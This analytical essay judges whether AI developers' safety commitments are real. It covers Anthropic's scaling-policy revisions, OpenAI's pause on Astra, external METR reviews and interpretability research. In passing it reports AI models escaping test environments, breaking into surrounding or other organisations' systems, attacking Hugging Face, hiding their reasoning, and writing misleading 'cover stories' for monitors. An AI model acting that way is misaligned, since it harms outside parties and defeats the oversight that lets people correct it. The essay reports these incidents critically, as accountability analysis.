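
### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell short of what a model's level required.

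The company expected the requirements of the third level, ASL-3, to become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. It also anticipated the argument that rivals' models might be just as dangerous. In a footnote, it wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic's scaling policy included an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces it through the different versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Few readers seem to have noticed the exception, and Anthropic's *Responsible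 Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

The promise first became expensive in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the costs were reasonable. In the same month, however, it changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls the change minor in its log of policy versions. The company had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

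In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from more modest safeguards and may raise them |
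| Theft of model weights by states | Anthropic must protect against it at a future level | Anthropic recommends protection to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | First threshold: a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Only threshold: a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Safeguards already in use | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and public safety goals that are not binding |

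Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already using but gave up a promise about future ones. It had never had to pause under that promise, but its models were getting close to one of the thresholds, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do that job, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The change saved less work than the dates might suggest, because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which address some of the same issues.

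In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That adds nothing to the commitment, because any company is free to pause. In the same update, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its new safety goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and it has since set more detailed goals for them. Launching a project is easier than stopping one, so the later goals will be a better test.

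Anthropic foresaw the disadvantages of pausing, and it benefited from the promise for more than two years before withdrawing it. The withdrawal brought bad publicity. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. A company with a symbolic programme would also have avoided pausing, but it would probably have kept the impressive wording and declared that none of its models had reached the threshold. Anthropic publicly explained the change and listed the parts of its plan that had failed. This is modest evidence that the company is honest, but not that it would pause despite the disadvantages.

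### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so one company acting alone can't achieve what all of them could together. If one stops to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence the industry. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

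Anthropic adds that a single company may be unable to implement some of the safeguards it once planned. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can currently secure model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have left it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much its models added to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option, and also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit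 that a model had crossed a threshold.

They also argue that a pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that reporting an unacceptable risk but releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect. They think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the problem. They add that it could have made promises that are easier to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases very capable models.

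Other critics are harsher. The Future of Life Institute quotes reviewers who think such changes have weakened safety frameworks throughout the industry and call them a "moving goalpost". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's new policy an announcement that the company is "open for business", and thinks it has always paid too little attention to the harm its current products can do.

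The argument about rivals could be right. If a careful company stops for two years and a careless one takes its place, the world may be no safer. But a company could make this argument however dangerous its own model was. Anthropic sets two conditions under which it would still delay, but it judges for itself whether it has a clear lead, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel the other condition. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, but it promised to pause anyway. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about any promise that becomes harder to keep when rivals don't match it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a prediction market in which the estimated chance of Anthropic ever pausing fell from about a third to about 2% as the company revised its policy.

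### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the clause about rivals that OpenAI added in April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release only after it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". An outsider can easily check for the announcement, but the other conditions depend mostly on OpenAI's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticising the same revision, found that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to models at its highest risk level, Critical.

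The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also list Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The institute advises Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding" and says it is unclear who at the company could halt a release without the agreement of its top executives. Its main recommendations for Meta are measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework, with no mention of pausing. A buyer who depends on either company's pledge would need to compare the old and new wording to see how much a particular condition changed, because a panel's summary can't show this.

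### The pause in work on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this rating for its next model, Astra. The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

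OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

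OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and reported that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) that the company had released the model by 4 September.

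The work changed how the model behaved. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking exercises to see whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

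The pause was therefore substantive, but OpenAI had reasons for it besides safety. It stopped for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. After that, even a company indifferent to safety might have stopped to avoid another scandal or a lawsuit.

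OpenAI could have foreseen in general terms what it would have to give up, since it had defined the Critical level nearly three years earlier. Publicity also made up for some of the loss. Announcing that a model may be dangerously good at hacking advertises the model, which is what Altman had accused Anthropic of doing with Mythos. But a company with a symbolic programme could have rated Astra one level lower, or announced new safeguards without interrupting any training. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it tightened its controls on 7 August, before it could say whether Astra had reached the Critical level.

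OpenAI slowed down alone for a few weeks and still released one of the most capable models of the autumn, which suggests that a leading developer can pause briefly and stay competitive. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is mainly about long pauses, or pauses that may never end because nobody knows how to build the missing safeguard.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this research over four years.

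The promise is smaller than it sounds because it covers only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the promise would still be for 20 units, or 2% of the new total. Spread evenly over four years, that would give the team five units a year. OpenAI did not specify a yearly amount or promise to publish the team's use, so outsiders had no simple way to check whether it kept the promise.

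OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team was hardest to keep at the start, when chips were scarce and OpenAI also needed them for its products. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also describe the pledge as unfulfilled.

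The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still provide the full amount. But unless it publishes figures, the best evidence of what happened is the insiders' accounts, which agree with one another. OpenAI now devotes about 20% extra to monitoring, but this doesn't fulfil the pledge, because monitoring checks models while they run and is not research into how to align them.

OpenAI could easily have foreseen this cost, and it got most of the publicity from the announcement itself. A company with a symbolic programme would have done much the same: announce a large number, give no way to measure it, and then use the chips elsewhere. The team did publish research before it closed, so the promise was not completely empty, but this is still the least favourable of these cases for the company involved.

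### Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept another commitment at considerable cost. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations collapsed.

President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk.

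The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation and the orders against Anthropic, finding that they were probably unconstitutional retaliation for its views. A second, parallel designation remained in force. In August, as Nolan reports, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. These rulings concern what the government may do to a company that refuses, and don't settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

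The benefit of the publicity is hard to measure. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the dispute strengthened Anthropic's reputation among businesses that want AI they can trust, and points out that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in late May. But the company's rapid revenue growth could explain the increase by itself. Consumers who download an app in sympathy can make up for a lost government contract only if they keep using the app and pay for it.

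Anthropic could have foreseen losing the contract, which was worth less than 1% of the $30 billion it raised from investors that month, but it could hardly have expected to become the first American company to receive the designation publicly. Its first refusal is therefore evidence only that it would give up a fairly small sum. Its conduct afterwards is more informative, because it could have tried to end the dispute by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but in October it was still warning investors about the damage. A company with a symbolic programme would probably have signed the contract and kept general language about responsible use on its website.

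This is good evidence that Anthropic takes those two limits seriously, but the limits are narrow. A company can refuse two uses at great expense and still contribute to serious harm through the uses it permits. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and now seek defence work. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The institute recommends stronger safeguards for military use of Anthropic's models.

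*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers an explanation for why Anthropic kept one commitment and dropped the other in the same month. Customers could see and reward the refusal, which involved a famous opponent and a court case, but they could not see a decision about whether to train the next model. The essay gives the example of SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, and investors showed no sign of caring.

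The explanation is plausible, but the two promises also differed in how much business they put at risk. The Pentagon was one customer, while a pause could have stopped development of everything Anthropic sells. Under either explanation, a company's willingness to refuse a customer in public is a poor guide to whether it would delay its own most profitable model.

### What a safety measure costs in performance

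Some safety measures make a model less capable, and a company can measure how much by testing the model with and without them. In an invented example, a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data to limit misuse. The model scores 80% on a hacking test, and would have scored 90% with the material. The previous model scored 30%.

The developer has given up 10 points of a possible 60-point gain, or a sixth. The change is substantive, since it alters the model the company releases. But the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, so defenders should prepare for a more dangerous model.

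The removal matters more if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove filters or train the model to stop refusing. Teaching the model something it never learned takes more effort, although someone with suitable data could try.

The developer in this example can foresee the lower score, because removing the material is meant to lower it, and favourable headlines might make up for some lost sales. A company with a symbolic programme could announce the same removal without publishing either score, or remove so little that the score stayed close to 90%. When a developer says it has made a model less dangerous, a buyer or regulator should therefore ask for the model's scores with and without the safety measure, and for the score of the model being replaced.

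## Who has authority inside the company, and what reviewers with access find

A company delays a model or makes it less capable for safety's sake only if someone inside has the authority to insist. Some responsible-AI teams lack that authority. They write principles and review projects, but product teams release what they would have released anyway.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern, known as decoupling, in 1977. An organisation adopts a formal structure because outsiders expect one, but its daily work doesn't change. For example, a developer might set up an ethics board because large customers ask whether it has one. The members take their work seriously and the sales team sends customers the minutes, but no engineer has to read them. The board reassures customers without anyone lying to them, but it doesn't affect any product.

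### What gives an ethics office power

In 1971 David Hickson and colleagues proposed that a department has power when the rest of the organisation depends on it. Their theory has three conditions, which also help to tell a working ethics office from a symbolic one:

- The department deals with an uncertainty that matters to the organisation. An ethics office might decide whether a hiring model is likely to disadvantage older applicants, and what to change if it is.
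- The organisation can't easily replace it. People who understand both ethics and engineering, and whom engineers will listen to, are hard to find.
- Its work is central. Other teams' work passes through it, and would soon suffer if it closed.

An outsider can start by asking what would go wrong at the company next month without its responsible-AI office. If the only consequence would be some bad publicity, the office is probably symbolic.

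Google's external council of 2019 would have failed this test. Google asked it to consider uncertain subjects, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and some members may have known things that Google's staff did not. But they were unpaid volunteers, and no project had to wait for their approval. The council's design is better evidence that it would have failed than its closure after nine days. Even a council with a veto could have closed that early without disrupting anything, because it would not yet have reviewed any projects.

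An office without formal power can still have a substantive effect. For example, a talk or even a poster might lead a researcher to notice a problem and change a model. Formal power is therefore better treated as a predictor of whether an office will change anything than as part of the definition of substance.

An office with a veto may still get poor results. It may have too few staff to check more than a handful of projects, or it may waive its rules whenever a deadline is close. The people it is supposed to oversee may even take control of it and use it to hide misconduct.

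An ethics office usually gets its power from people the company can't ignore, such as customers, a government, or employees who would be hard to replace. California's SB 53 provides a little of this power, because an executive who overrules the staff responsible for a safety framework can expose the company to a fine. Public distrust can have a similar effect, but only while people are paying attention.

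### What responsible-AI staff report

Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about putting AI ethics into practice at technology companies and found three main obstacles. Product launches took priority, ethics was hard to measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships.

These obstacles can stop an ethics team even when nobody opposes it. Suppose a reviewer finds, two weeks before launch, that a product works badly for people with strong accents. The product manager can say exactly what a delay would cost, while the reviewer can only estimate the harm. If the manager agrees to fix the problem in the next version but then moves to another team, the reviewer has to persuade the new manager.

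In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) studied what had worked in getting companies to prioritise responsible AI. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023, in industries including finance, healthcare and entertainment. Every participant named publicity, specifically the fear of bad press, as a major reason for companies to prioritise this work. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this "the most effective thing".

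Concern about reputation can lead to substantive work by employees who already want to do it. A newspaper story about a rival gives them an argument that their managers will accept. Some managers also fear even lawsuits with little legal merit, because the court process could make embarrassing documents public.

But the same fear can lead companies to hide good work. One participant's social-media company was working on responsible AI but would not discuss it or make it visible, in case journalists criticised the attempt. This is another reason not to treat a zero on a scorecard of public documents as proof that a company does nothing. Good press seemed to matter much less, although one participant said a public ethics award had encouraged their organisation to live up to it.

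Familiar problems also get more attention. A participant from manufacturing said that fairness and privacy got "great traction", while accountability, transparency and effects on workers were less clear. Many participants thought generative AI had made people more aware of the risks, but in many cases excitement about building products grew faster than concern.

Both studies depend on what staff chose to tell researchers. Wang, Datta and Dickerson recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and referrals, so people who care about responsible AI are probably overrepresented. Most of the participants worked outside the few companies that build the most powerful models. The studies are good evidence of how these programmes succeed or fail, but not of how often they do.

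### Questions about authority

An outsider can turn these findings into four questions.

| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can delay a release? | A named person or group whose approval the company needs | A team that "advises", or whose objections executives can override without giving a reason |
| To whom does that person report? | The board, or an executive whose pay doesn't depend on launches | The head of the product under review |
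| What has the company stopped or changed as a result? | Dated examples, with the product and the change | General statements, or a record in which every project passed |
| How have budget, staff and departures changed? | Resources that keep pace with the company's products | A shrinking share of staff, a dissolved team, or several senior resignations |

A safety team's headcount can be misleading when the rest of the company is growing too. If the team grows from 20 people to 30 while the company grows from 500 to 1,500, its share of the staff falls from 4% to 2%. If the number of models under review also triples, the team has half as much staff time for each one.

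A reviewer with real authority may block few projects, because engineers may never propose what they know it will reject. Projects that changed are therefore worth asking about, as well as those that stopped. The company should also explain who asked for a delay. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an exchange in which Dario Amodei listed costly things that Anthropic had done for safety, including delaying Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act, in ways that were not obvious to the public. A delay is better evidence of the safety team's authority if the sales team objected to it than if both teams wanted it.

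The power to stop a release may not be enough, because a developer's own staff and AI agents can use a model for months before customers do, and a model can cause damage during testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The critic Nathan Calvin, to whom Amodei was replying, complains that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does include a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally. An outsider should ask who can refuse approval at that stage and who can stop a training run.

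A company that advertises its ethics office should be able to say what powers the office has. If it answers specific questions with a link to its principles, that is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since the person answering may not know.

### What reviewers with access found

Reviewers with access to a company's internal information can sometimes find out whether its review process works, which outsiders may not learn from reading a description of it. Much of the recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

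*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment, published on 20 October. The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's August report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

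Given that reason, Anthropic's programme deserves much less credit for the result. A company with equally capable models and much weaker safeguards might also have received a verdict of "low". The verdict depends on limits that developers are working hard to remove, so it could change with the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore probably have been too optimistic. Public documents can also make a company look worse than it is, for example when it keeps security measures secret, so outsiders can't correct for missing information by always assuming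 the worst.

METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

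In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Anthropic may have reached that view independently, but the sequence shows why readers should consider METR's doubts about the threshold as well as its agreement about the overall risk.

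Some of the bad news came from Anthropic itself, which disclosed in the August report that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months without anyone there noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its earlier estimate of that risk. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". A company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to publish either change, although a long technical report is unlikely to draw much attention to them.

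Preparing for a review can also uncover problems before the reviewers reach any conclusion. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR's review found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

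Other companies have had similar reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. But the reviews of Anthropic's reports are unusually detailed, so it would be unfair to assume that a rival with fewer published criticisms has fewer problems.

### Who pays reviewers and what they may publish

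A reviewer who depends on a company's money has a reason to be gentle, and the review fee may be only a small part of that money. If a consultancy earns 20 times as much from selling a developer other services as it does from assessing it, a harsh verdict puts both sources of income at risk.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out Anthropic's standard that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Readers may want to ask whether any evaluator sells other services to Anthropic or earns money from Anthropic's products.

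METR, which accepts donations, may have social as well as financial ties to the companies it reviews. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify some people at METR from auditing Anthropic. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

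Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is weak on this point because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it isn't just a friendly reviewer. But METR agreed with Anthropic in all its recent reviews that the risk was low, so those reviews don't show what would happen if it concluded the opposite shortly before a valuable release.

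The rules on publication have improved. When Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review, Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

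METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence was missing. If it could not have disclosed this, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

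Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to rivals, but the secrecy leaves readers dependent on the reviewers' judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same transcripts because they lack the known rules that an accountant can apply to a company's books. METR itself reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

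If the evidence can't be public, a company could at least show it to a second team with no ties to the first and let both publish their conclusions. Before relying on any review, a reader should find out what the reviewers saw, who chose it, what the company could remove, and whether the reviewers could say that something was missing.

### What employees say

Employees may know things that neither public documents nor a short review would reveal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious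 the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

Two dozen sources show that the disagreement is real, but not what share of the staff agrees with them. Anonymous sources may also be trying to win an argument at work. But employees who own shares could lose money if releases slow down, so their warnings go against their financial interests. Anthropic's alignment lead had already written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

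The claims also differ in how well outsiders could check them. The claim that executives will choose profit is a prediction about other people's motives. But Mills' sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them, and evaluators with access to the models could test that claim.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also pointed to a delay in the first stage of a recent model's training, which allowed time for more security. That delay is the most useful part of the replies because it has already happened, so a reviewer could find out how long it lasted and who ordered it.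 In these replies, neither company identified anyone who could stop a release its chief executive wanted.

Silence from former employees is weak evidence that all is well. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. A prospective employee can ask to see any such agreement before accepting a job, and ask people who have left the safety team whether they are free to explain why they left.

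## A worked judgement of interpretability research at leading developers

If employees warn that an unreleased model hides its reasoning, mechanistic interpretability research ought to show whether they are right. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all do some of this research. Outsiders will find it hard to judge, because the papers are technical and often impressive whether or not anyone at the company acts on them.

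### Whether reputation would pay for it

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of research. They considered what a company gains from each type through its reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They left out the companies' values because it is unclear how those would affect the choice between types.

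| Type of research | Share of papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% | Prevents offensive replies | Helps to avoid illegal content | Large, because chatbots become much more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% | Weak with customers, stronger with recruits | Could help a company meet explainability rules, or hasten such rules | Indirect but possibly large |
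| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% | Avoids embarrassing behaviour | Matters for driverless cars and surgical robots | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Supports claims of safety, unless the model fails | Regulators increasingly require them | Some insight into capabilities |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1% | May alarm the public | May prompt new rules or lawsuits | Small |
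| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0% | Mainly among experts | No relevant rules known | Could make riskier models usable |

The most common type of research is also the one that most obviously improves the product. Interpretability is the second most common, even though most customers never see it. Good work in the field can help attract recruits, who are able to recognise it, but hiring does not fully explain the numbers, since all three companies want the same researchers and Anthropic wrote most of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain its larger share. Chris Olah, who founded the field, is one of Anthropic's co-founders.

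The paper gives the total for this category as 19 in a heading but 17 in the text, which credits Anthropic with "12 out of the 17". The categories add up to 80 only if the total is 19, which also matches the 24%. If the 12 is correct, Anthropic wrote 63% of the interpretability papers, or 71% if the total is 17.

Interpretability may also make up a smaller share of the companies' work than of their publications. Research on robustness can help attackers, so companies have a good reason to keep some of it private, whereas interpretability research is relatively safe to publish.

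There does not seem to be a newer count on the same basis. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, classified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability up to March 2025, but they combined interpretability with transparency and added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. The 24% therefore describes the period before mid-2024 fairly well but is unreliable for 2026.

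The judgement about customers may need updating too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business from big companies. That covers safety in general, and a bank may care about reliability or data protection without knowing anything about interpretability research. Still, interpretability papers contribute to the reputation for safety that helps attract those customers.

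### What the companies want from it

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the interviewer suggested to Amodei that a cynic would call his company's mission marketing. Amodei gave interpretability as his first example in reply, and added that Anthropic had published all of this work so that others could benefit. Publishing does help rivals, but recruits also learn about the research that way.

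Amodei's long-run aim in the essay is a "brain scan" that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power and its vulnerability to jailbreaks. He also describes commercial uses. Companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because a few mistakes could be very harmful, and interpretability could help them set limits on the errors. In biology, models find patterns in DNA and proteins that scientists struggle to understand, and interpretability could help explain those patterns.

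These aims overlap, but progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. Delaney and colleagues point out that a better understanding of neural networks could help developers design more useful ones. A company could therefore truthfully credit interpretability with improving a product that is no safer than before.

Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In the same essay, he bet that a dependable scan for very advanced models would exist within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). The two statements may describe different standards, but he does not specify which problems count or what "reliably" means. An outsider could make the goal checkable by proposing a pass-or-fail test, though the exact numbers would be debatable. For example, an independent team could plant 20 different faults in a copy of a current model,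 and Anthropic would pass if its researchers found at least 15 of them by examining the model's internals, without seeing its training data.

He also expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested models at its fourth safety level. Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for that level, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether this happened. He thought scans were still too immature for governments to require, but that governments should make companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release.

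Since then, two of the leading teams have narrowed their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to practical problems on which it can measure progress, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, but now gives more priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

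Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. Lindsey also lists "legible public communication" about the causes as a need. A clear explanation after an incident helps the public and also protects the company's reputation.

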